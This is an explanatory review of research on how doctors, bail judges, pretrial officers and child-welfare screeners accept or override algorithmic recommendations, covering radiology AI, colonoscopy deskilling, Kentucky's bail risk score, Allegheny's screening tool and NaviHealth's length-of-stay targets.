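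All three groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it, but accepting or rejecting non-standard advice made no clear difference to the ratings. Because a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, either the rejection or the dose could explain the lower ratings. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates these explanations.

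| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group gave lower ratings when the AI had recommended the other dose. The evidence for this gap is strong among American adults for both doses (p = 0.001 and p = 0.003). The gap is clear only for the non-standard dose among the German physicians (p = 0.01), and only for the standard dose among German adults (p = 0.01).

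In all these experiments the patient had already come to harm, and participants read only a short account of the case, whereas real jurors would hear experts explain why the doctor disagreed with the AI. The experiments also leave out cases where a radiologist wrongly accepts a flag, which usually leads to an unnecessary test and seldom to a lawsuit. Liability should therefore make radiologists more reluctant to reject a flag, but not to question an all-clear. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, told Penn State that this pushes radiologists to agree with AI and passes the cost of needless tests to patients. But the studies measured only jurors' opinions, so they don't show whether liability changes how radiologists read scans.

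### Endoscopists on days without AI

Doctors can object to an AI's mistake only if they can spot it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. If the AI misses one, the endoscopist has to find it without the AI's help.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether a colonoscopy was done with AI. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 endoscopists. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points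 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Other changes at the clinics could explain what looks like a loss of skill. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they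 were rushing.

Endoscopists using AI also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier, though after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may overstate the benefits of AI because their comparison groups include doctors whose unaided performance AI has already weakened. Busier clinics or different patients could also explain the lower detection, both with and without AI.

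The largest drops were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of that may be chance, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers described it as hypothesis-generating.

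A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured skill by counting the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

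| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The trial is too small to be fully reassuring. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian endoscopists had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were switching between days with and without it. If people look less carefully when they are used to having help, the effect might fade once the help is gone for good, in which case both results would be correct.

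### Telling lost skill from lost nerve

Doctors who override AI less often than they used to may have become worse at spotting its mistakes or less willing to object to them. Researchers can tell which by recording each doctor's conclusion before the doctor sees the AI's answer, but not by counting overrides alone.

If an AI misreads 100 scans, doctors might at first read 80 of them correctly on their own and keep 72 of those readings after seeing the AI's answer. A year later, they might contradict the AI on only 54. If they now read only 60 correctly on their own and keep 54 of those readings, they are as firm as before but less skilled. If they still read 80 correctly but give up 26 of those readings, they are as skilled as before but more deferential.

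A fall in correct first readings could also mean that doctors have stopped trying because they expect the AI to catch what they miss. Testing them on days when they know the AI is off would help show whether this is the cause. If their performance recovers at once, they were saving effort. If it recovers after a few weeks of practice, they had probably formed a habit or lost some skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

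A sensible doctor will sometimes give up a correct reading because the AI is often right and its wrong answer is persuasive, not because the doctor is afraid to object. A hospital could ask doctors to record privately, separately from the official report, how likely they think it is that the AI is wrong. This could help distinguish doctors who doubt the AI but sign off on its answer from those it has convinced, which are different problems.

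In an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). They were clearly not deferring to the AI, but they don't seem to have been good at recognising when it was right. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the rates aren't perfectly comparable.

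### After hundreds of disagreements

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides the longest record of doctors disagreeing with an AI. It covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large academic health system that, between 2019 and 2022, introduced an AI tool to detect blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. In the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

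The researchers say that radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have begun to defer to them. Radiologists see the AI's verdict before they read the scan, so there is no independent first reading to show which explanation is correct. Patient death rates were roughly unchanged, but they would not reveal a modest rise in wrong diagnoses.

Knowing how many flags were false would help. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found that similar AI tools detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without clots. For only 12% of flags to be false at that accuracy, more than half of the scanned patients would need to have clots, which seems far too many. If this tool was no better than average, the radiologists were accepting many false alarms by the second year. But it may well have been better, in which case 12% could be about right.

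Individual radiologists differed widely. Even after five years, some rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Those who moved their cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI most often, at 91%. Agreement was 81% both among those who looked at few alerts and among those who looked at many. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked at few were ignoring the AI, while those who looked at many were checking it closely. Two radiologists may therefore have the same override rate even though one ignores the AI and the other checks it closely.

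*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors correct their view of an AI when they see the results of their decisions. In the first part, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately.

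Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, but physicians still trusted the labels and failed to notice that it was useless.

The evidence each physician had was weaker than it sounds. A physician who followed the labels left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. Among treated patients, the recovery rates in the two groups would differ by more than 14 points about a third of the time by chance alone. Physicians who trusted the AI therefore gave themselves little opportunity to find out it was wrong, much like the nurse who drew blood after an alert she doubted.

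Doctors may learn more from errors they can see. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists said they had learned which findings their AI often got wrong and checked those more carefully. If their accounts are accurate, they have become better at telling its errors from its correct answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that clinicians' trust sometimes collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even when it was performing as well as expected. That would make them more willing to object to all of its answers, including the correct ones.

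Neither the radiology records nor the drug experiment isolates what a doctor does on the next case after learning who was right. Researchers might be able to test this with the hospital records by comparing how often radiologists reject flags after a later scan has proved them right with how often they do so after one has proved them wrong. But only 1,375 patients in the AI group had another scan within 30 days, an average of three or four per radiologist, and few of those scans would have followed a disagreement. A later scan can also be misleading, because treatment may have dissolved a clot that was there earlier. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan instead to use the tool's gradual introduction to estimate its effect on radiologists' diagnostic skill and, separately, on how they weigh missed clots against false alarms.

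## Bail judges who depart from a risk score

American bail judges can reject an algorithm's advice about as freely as radiologists can. In Kentucky, a judge only had to say "flight risk" to a court employee over the phone to do so. The algorithm never reverses a judge's decision, so bail shows how people use a strong right to override, but not how they respond to being overruled. It also shows what happens when following a machine's advice protects people from blame.

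After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial and on what conditions. Judges often require money bail, a deposit that defendants can lose if they miss court or commit another crime. People who can't pay stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A pretrial risk score is meant to help judges decide by estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released.

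### Kentucky's score and the 2011 law

From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky calculated its score from a checklist of 12 questions. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant who already had a case pending got 7 points, by far the most for any answer. Having no verified local address, a past failure to appear in court and a previous misdemeanor conviction each added 2. A defendant with all four had 13 points and was moderate risk, but a previous felony conviction would add 1 point and make the defendant high risk. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned the judge with details of the case, and the judge decided within minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the number of points.

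House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional. It recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could still require money bail from any defendant if they gave a reason.

The legislature was asking judges for a large change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about 32% of defendants without money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14.

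### How often judges departed

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, to about 46%, so judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law's effects, found that these gains faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants.

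These findings are compatible with Albright's. Defendants who would have paid bail go free whether or not a judge requires it, so judges can become much more lenient about bail without many more people being released. Albright's 15 points are also an average over two years, so the effect could have declined during that time.

If Kentucky's judges did gradually return to money bail, they objected to the recommendation more often over time. NaviHealth's case managers, whose company refused most of their requests, said they came to ask less often. The contrast fits the idea that people keep objecting when their objections succeed. But the judges also had an established practice to return to and no manager setting them a target, so the comparison is only suggestive.

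In slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright reports that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. If judges had always followed the score, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have avoided money bail, a gap of 3.3 points. After the law, 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants actually avoided it, a gap of 9.3 points.

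Part of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, compared with an average response of about 15 points. Albright suggests that how well the recommendation protects judges from blame may depend on who lives in the county. The evidence for this is indirect, because the court records don't measure how much blame judges expected.

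### Similar scores, different advice

Comparing bail decisions before and after the law can't isolate the effect of the recommendation, because the law had more than 100 sections. Albright therefore excluded offences for which the law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, and used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them. The chance of release without money bail rose from 31% to about 46% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants.

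That estimate may be too high. The law also required judges to consider risk levels, so some judges may have been responding to information they had previously ignored. To separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the information, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 had a recommendation for release.

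Besides the recommendation, the risk level judges heard changed at that line from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in lenient bail before the law from the gap after it. He did the same calculation at the line between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides of that line, so the result helps to show how often judges had been using the levels.

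| Gap in lenient bail between defendants just below and just above the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (scores 13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk (scores 5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower line, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards. Albright takes this to mean that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. If R is the effect of the recommendation in percentage points and L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then at the upper line

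$$R = 6.2 - (1 - 0.80)\,L.$$

Given the earlier gap of 6.5 points, L is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by roughly 30% to 40% for defendants near the line.

This range understates the uncertainty because it allows for different values of L but treats the 80% as exact, although Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The estimate has also changed since Albright's 2024 version, which gave an effect of 50% for these defendants, the figure that McKay's article repeats.

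A simpler check supports the main result. People arrested for misdemeanors who scored zero were obviously low risk, so judges should have learned almost nothing new from hearing their risk level. The share of them given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### How advice gives cover

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see that the judge made a mistake, but when a defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out whether release would have been safe. Judges who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to require money bail even from people who are probably harmless.

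In Albright's model, judges weigh the two possible costs to themselves. They demand money when

$$p_m c_m > p_d c_d.$$

Here p_m is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be arrested again, and c_m is the judge's loss if that happens. The chance that the defendant can't pay bail and stays in jail is p_d, and c_d is the judge's loss from jailing someone.

Suppose half of defendants can't pay bail, and a judge considers a visible mistake five times as bad as jailing someone. The judge will require money bail from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, a visible mistake might be only four times as bad. The threshold then rises to 12.5%, and the judge releases defendants with a risk between 10% and 12.5% without money bail, even though the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't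 changed.

Following the recommendation became safer for judges in Kentucky, but rejecting it was still safer in one respect, because a judge who required money bail seldom risked being visibly wrong. This may help explain why so many judges kept rejecting it. Officials are more open to blame for an override when the algorithm recommends detention. Albright cites the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal over the low bail given to a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail didn't match the risk assessment, much as mock jurors blamed radiologists who had contradicted a correct AI.

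Elections show how judges respond when mistakes become riskier for them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. This is what we would expect if judges follow the algorithm to protect themselves from blame, since releasing someone against its advice is especially risky during a campaign. Judges who simply became tougher before elections would also detain more high-risk defendants, but they would reject more recommendations to release low-risk ones too.

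Kentucky's results have other possible explanations. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not doing so protected them. They may also have inferred from a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants that the risk was smaller than they had thought, since "moderate" only means riskier than "low". Albright's model rules this out by assuming that judges who know the level learn nothing more from the recommendation. Having to give a reason may also have discouraged some busy judges from departing from the recommendation, though a few words were enough.

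Albright's abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which is broader than the 2025 paper's reference to judges' liability. The broader wording suits the evidence better, because the data record what judges decided but not what they feared. Researchers could test more directly whether the recommendation protects judges from blame by checking whether it had a larger effect on judges who expected a close election than on those running unopposed.

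### Were the overrides any good?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges departed from 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

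The study counts defendants who paid money bail as released and those who couldn't pay as detained. If two judges set the same bail for similar defendants, one could appear to have overridden the algorithm only because the defendant had more money. Some of the releases counted as overrides may therefore have been attempts to follow the algorithm's advice. This may partly explain the 54%, which seems surprising if judges want to avoid blame, because they risk more blame by releasing someone whom the algorithm would detain.

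Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released by comparing judges who worked the same shift. These judges received cases more or less at random, so each saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and the defendants they released give a good idea of how the whole group would have behaved. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone had been released, then repeated this for groups with progressively lower risk scores.

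They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. This separates disagreement about how many people to detain from disagreement about who is riskiest. A judge who wants to detain more people than the algorithm does, but agrees about who is riskiest, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that level of release, while one who disagrees about who is riskiest will have a higher or lower rate.

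About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 42%.

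The misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The difference could be due to chance, but if judges had been good at detaining the riskiest defendants, the rate among those they released should have been clearly lower than the estimate for the whole group.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and the better judges overrode it about as often as the others. In signal detection terms, they seem to have had similar thresholds but better discrimination. A court couldn't identify them from override rates alone, and if it told every judge to override less, it would lose good decisions as well as bad ones.

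The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, which makes release depend on what defendants can afford. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this association was weak and could easily have arisen by chance, because the researchers tested several characteristics.

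Judges get little of the feedback they would need to improve. They can't find out whether the people they detain would have committed misconduct if released, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to another judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the defendants they released went on to commit misconduct. That would help judges learn from mistaken releases, but not from mistaken detentions.

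Judges elsewhere also differ widely in how often they follow the tool. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations*, a study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND, looked at cases where the tool recommended release. In these cases, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often they followed it, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

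The judges who followed the recommendations most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, yet the two groups' defendants had similar recidivism rates. The extra overrides therefore seem to have kept people in jail without lowering the recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more closely. In the mid-Atlantic city, though, about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be among them. Overrides can therefore reduce or increase racial disparities, depending on the judge.

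### After a violent rearrest

The closest evidence on how judges respond to a bad outcome also comes from Angelova and colleagues. They tracked each judge's decisions about other defendants for four shifts before and after the judge first heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

Judges became 5.4 points less likely to release the other defendants over the next four shifts. Most of the change affected low-risk defendants. Judges' overrides of recommendations to release them rose by 5.2 points. Release rates had returned to their earlier level by the fourth shift. Misconduct among released defendants did not clearly fall, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable drop.

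The release rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones. The standard error is 2.2 points in each group, so this difference is only suggestive. The evidence of a racial difference is stronger, since release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants.

After a bad outcome, these judges rejected the algorithm's recommendations to release more readily, but they don't seem to have become better at recognising when those recommendations were wrong. A judge who becomes more cautious will reject more recommendations to release and fewer to detain, so the overall override rate could stay the same even if the judge's behaviour changed considerably.

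The study doesn't show how judges respond when their own overrides end badly, because a different judge had usually made the earlier decision to release. To test that, researchers could take judges who had each released a defendant against the algorithm's advice, and compare those whose defendant was soon arrested for a violent crime with those whose defendant was not. Careless judges would have more such arrests, so the comparison would need to account for each judge's earlier record. If the arrest made judges less willing to release people against the algorithm's advice, that would show that a visible mistake can discourage later objections even when the right to override is unchanged.

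Judges are overruled by appeal courts, not by risk scores. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Manudeep Bhuller and Henrik Sigstad, on how judges respond when an appeal court reverses their sentences, as an example of a similar overreaction. A reversal is a closer parallel to being overruled by a machine than another defendant's crime is, because it overturns the judge's own decision. But an appeal court has legal authority over the judge and can explain what the judge got wrong, while a risk score has no such authority and gives only a level of risk.

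## Caseworkers whose departures from a score are policed

Kentucky's judges could reject a risk score with two words over the phone. Lower-ranked staff who calculate or act on such scores often have less freedom. Their employer may limit how often they depart from a score or make them ask a supervisor first, just as some nurses need a doctor's consent to ignore an alert. It may also discipline them when results differ too much from a prediction. Staff whose employer sides with the score may stop objecting, or they may keep disagreeing in ways that aren't counted as overrides.

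### Virginia's limit on overrides

Pretrial officers prepare the scores that bail judges see. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in this work and visited eight jurisdictions. Twenty-six of the interviewees were supervisors or data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia and included 16 public defenders as well as staff from 22 of the state's 35 pretrial agencies.

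In Virginia, an officer interviews the defendant in jail and fills in a list of risk factors, such as employment and any history of drug abuse. Points for these factors determine a risk level, and a grid combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. Officers may override the recommendation if they give the court a written reason, but state guidelines tell them to override no more than 15% of recommendations. Riley does not describe any supervisor who must approve an override.

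Officers know that the state tracks how often they override the tool. One officer who freely overrode the tool told Riley that the state had questioned him about it. The state never punished him, but he understood that it occasionally checked his compliance rate. An officer in a neighbouring jurisdiction never overrode the tool, believing that it gives the best results when staff administer it faithfully.

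A fixed limit on overrides can prevent good ones as well as bad ones. Suppose an officer handles 200 defendants and disagrees with 40 recommendations, but the limit allows only 30 overrides. The officer would sensibly save them for the clearest mistakes. This would look like a higher dissent threshold in the state's figures, even though the limit hasn't made the officer less sure about the other ten cases, and the officer may find another way to act on them.

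### Disagreement that leaves no override

The simplest alternative is to describe a defendant's circumstances to the court in writing, without formally overriding the score. Riley identifies this as one way around the 15% limit.

Officers can also change the answers that produce the score, because the risk factors are open to interpretation. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual lists treatment "in the past" as a sign of a history of drug abuse, but sets no limit on how long ago. When a defendant was close to a recommendation for release, one officer told Riley, "I will go back and play with it". Changing an answer usually didn't affect the recommendation. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the change if it seemed legitimate.

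| What the officer does | Counts towards the 15% | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Formally overrides the recommendation | Yes | The tool's recommendation, the officer's, and a written reason |
| Adds a note about the defendant's circumstances | No | The tool's recommendation and the note |
| Changes an answer until the recommendation changes | No | A recommendation that seems to be the tool's own |

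Changing an answer is the hardest of these to detect, because the officer and the tool then appear to agree. If Virginia used the same records to evaluate the tool, it would credit the tool with the officer's judgment. The officer also gives no reasons that a judge could question.

Riley counts all three as overrides. They differ in how closely rules govern them, whether they leave a record that identifies the officer, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. By this definition, the state's override rate measures only part of officers' dissent, and a stricter limit could lower the rate even if officers disagreed as much as before.

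It is less clear that the limit causes the workarounds. The officer who adjusted answers didn't mention the limit, and staff elsewhere found informal methods where no formal override existed. The head of one pretrial service brought cake to judges' meetings and arranged for her supervisors' written narratives to go into the case papers. Kentucky has since moved its scoring to state-run call centres and adopted a tool that needs no interview, which leaves officers little chance to adjust the inputs. But they still write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and drug use that can persuade a judge to ignore the score. Riley's interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or whether anyone adopted them after being refused an override.

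### Officers who want the judge to overrule them

Some officers found it easier to object to the tool because a judge could overrule them. One would recommend against bond for anyone charged with rape, even if the tool recommended release, because of what people would say if the defendant raped again. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me", the officer told Riley. If the judge then released the defendant, the judge would be responsible.

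Being overruled discourages people most when they care about the outcome and get nothing from having objected. An officer who mainly wants a record of having objected gets that even if the judge refuses, so being overruled may not discourage them. But the objection may harm the defendant, since a judge who trusts the officer may keep in jail someone the officer expected the judge to release.

Agreeing with the tool did little to protect these officers from blame. Prosecutors held them personally responsible for its recommendations, most often in cases of domestic violence or sexual offences against children. After many uncomfortable conversations, one agency began printing a disclaimer on every report, saying that the software generated the recommendation and that the recommendation did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, could at least point to a recommendation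 that the legislature had written into law.

### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records of welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. It predicts whether the county will place each child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. Each prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20, and staff see the highest score for any child in the report.

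If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the report also gets a "mandatory screen-in" label. Screeners can still close the report without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

For a time the tool showed some wrong scores because faulty database queries returned zeros for events that had happened. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated from corrected data. It covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

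| Reports | Investigated |
|---|---|
| Should carry the label, before the tool | 58% |
| Should carry the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Carried the label | 66% |
| Carried the label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners closed about a third of the labelled reports, even though each closure needed approval, and they closed more of those labelled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the screeners had chosen well. When scores were too high, screeners clearly corrected for the error only in the top range.

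The label figures give a rough estimate of how well screeners distinguished wrong labels from correct ones (d′). Screeners closed 43% of the wrongly labelled reports. If they closed 29% of the correctly labelled ones, the same share as for all reports that should have had the label, d′ is −0.18 − (−0.55), or about 0.4. That is low, but it probably understates their skill, because even a correct score measures only one kind of risk. A screener may have good reason to close a correctly labelled report, for example because the county has just investigated the family.

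Screeners could resist the faulty scores without noticing the fault. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still had the correct information. Anyone who relied partly on those sources would have made decisions that followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff hired later might depend on it more.

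A randomised experiment also found that workers used a score without simply obeying it. *Better Together?* (2025) randomised by family whether child-protection workers had access to an algorithm's score. Access reduced harm to children, but workers did not intervene more often with the children the algorithm rated at high risk. Their discussions moved towards matters the tool didn't cover. The experiment tested the effect of having a score, though, not of needing permission to depart from it.

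### What the supervisor's consent does

De-Arteaga and colleagues give the final decision on each Allegheny report, which combines the screener's judgment with the supervisor's. Supervisors evidently approved many closures, but the figures don't show how many they refused or how many screeners wanted but never requested. Requiring approval could have done little more than add a step, or it could have stopped a large share of objections.

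The rise from 58% to 71% doesn't settle this either, because a high score may persuade a screener who doesn't mind asking for approval. The county could separate the effect of the score from that of the label and the approval rule, because two reports can show the same score when only one has the label. For example, a report with a placement score of 19 and a report with a placement score of 17 but a high risk of a further report can both show 19, and only the first has the label. Comparing reports that show the same score but have placement scores just above and just below 18 would give a good estimate of the combined effect of the label and the approval rule.

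The county would need to log requests as well as decisions to show how a refusal affects whether a screener objects again. If the shift rota determines which supervisor handles a request, some screeners will by chance get stricter supervisors than others. Researchers could check whether those screeners make requests less often afterwards, including on shifts with a more lenient supervisor.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises interview research in which Allegheny's screeners said they had learned little about how the tool worked and found its behaviour unreliable. They made a collaborative game of trying to understand it. People in that position can object when they know something about a family that the tool seems not to account for, but they have trouble telling when its score is likely to be more accurate than their own judgment.

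*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) reports that American child-welfare workers were frustrated by pressure from above to use algorithms to standardise decisions. This is a general finding, and pressure to use a score is different from pressure not to contradict it. The finding is also compatible with the Allegheny figures, since people can resent a tool, feel watched and still close a third of the reports it labels mandatory. Those figures end in December 2017, so they can't show whether the pressure grew later.

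Research on race gives the county a reason to keep overrides possible. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, one study found that screeners' overrides made decisions less racially biased than the tool's predictions alone would have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not clearly widen or narrow racial gaps. These findings are compatible because the first compares screeners' decisions with the tool's predictions alone, while the second compares screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced.

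### Held to a predicted length of stay

NaviHealth's case managers had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days predicted by the company's tool, nH Predict. The target had originally been 3%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024). It limited the difference between actual and predicted stays rather than how often case managers could override the tool. nH Predict makes its predictions by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of six million patients.

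The tighter target left case managers very little room to keep patients longer than predicted. If a case manager has 20 patients with a predicted stay of 16.6 days each, the total is 332 days. A 3% margin allows about ten extra days, and a 1% margin allows just over three. Under the 1% margin, one patient who needs four more days would break the target unless another leaves early. Virginia's limit restricts how many times an officer may object, while under a target like this each objection on behalf of one patient leaves fewer extra days for the others.

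Physicians at the company could have corrected the tool's mistakes. But the Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm when staff argued that patients needed more time. STAT (2023) found that in 2021 these refusals turned employees' frustration into open conflict. KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024) reports that some employees described a "moral crisis" in which the company unfairly denied care.

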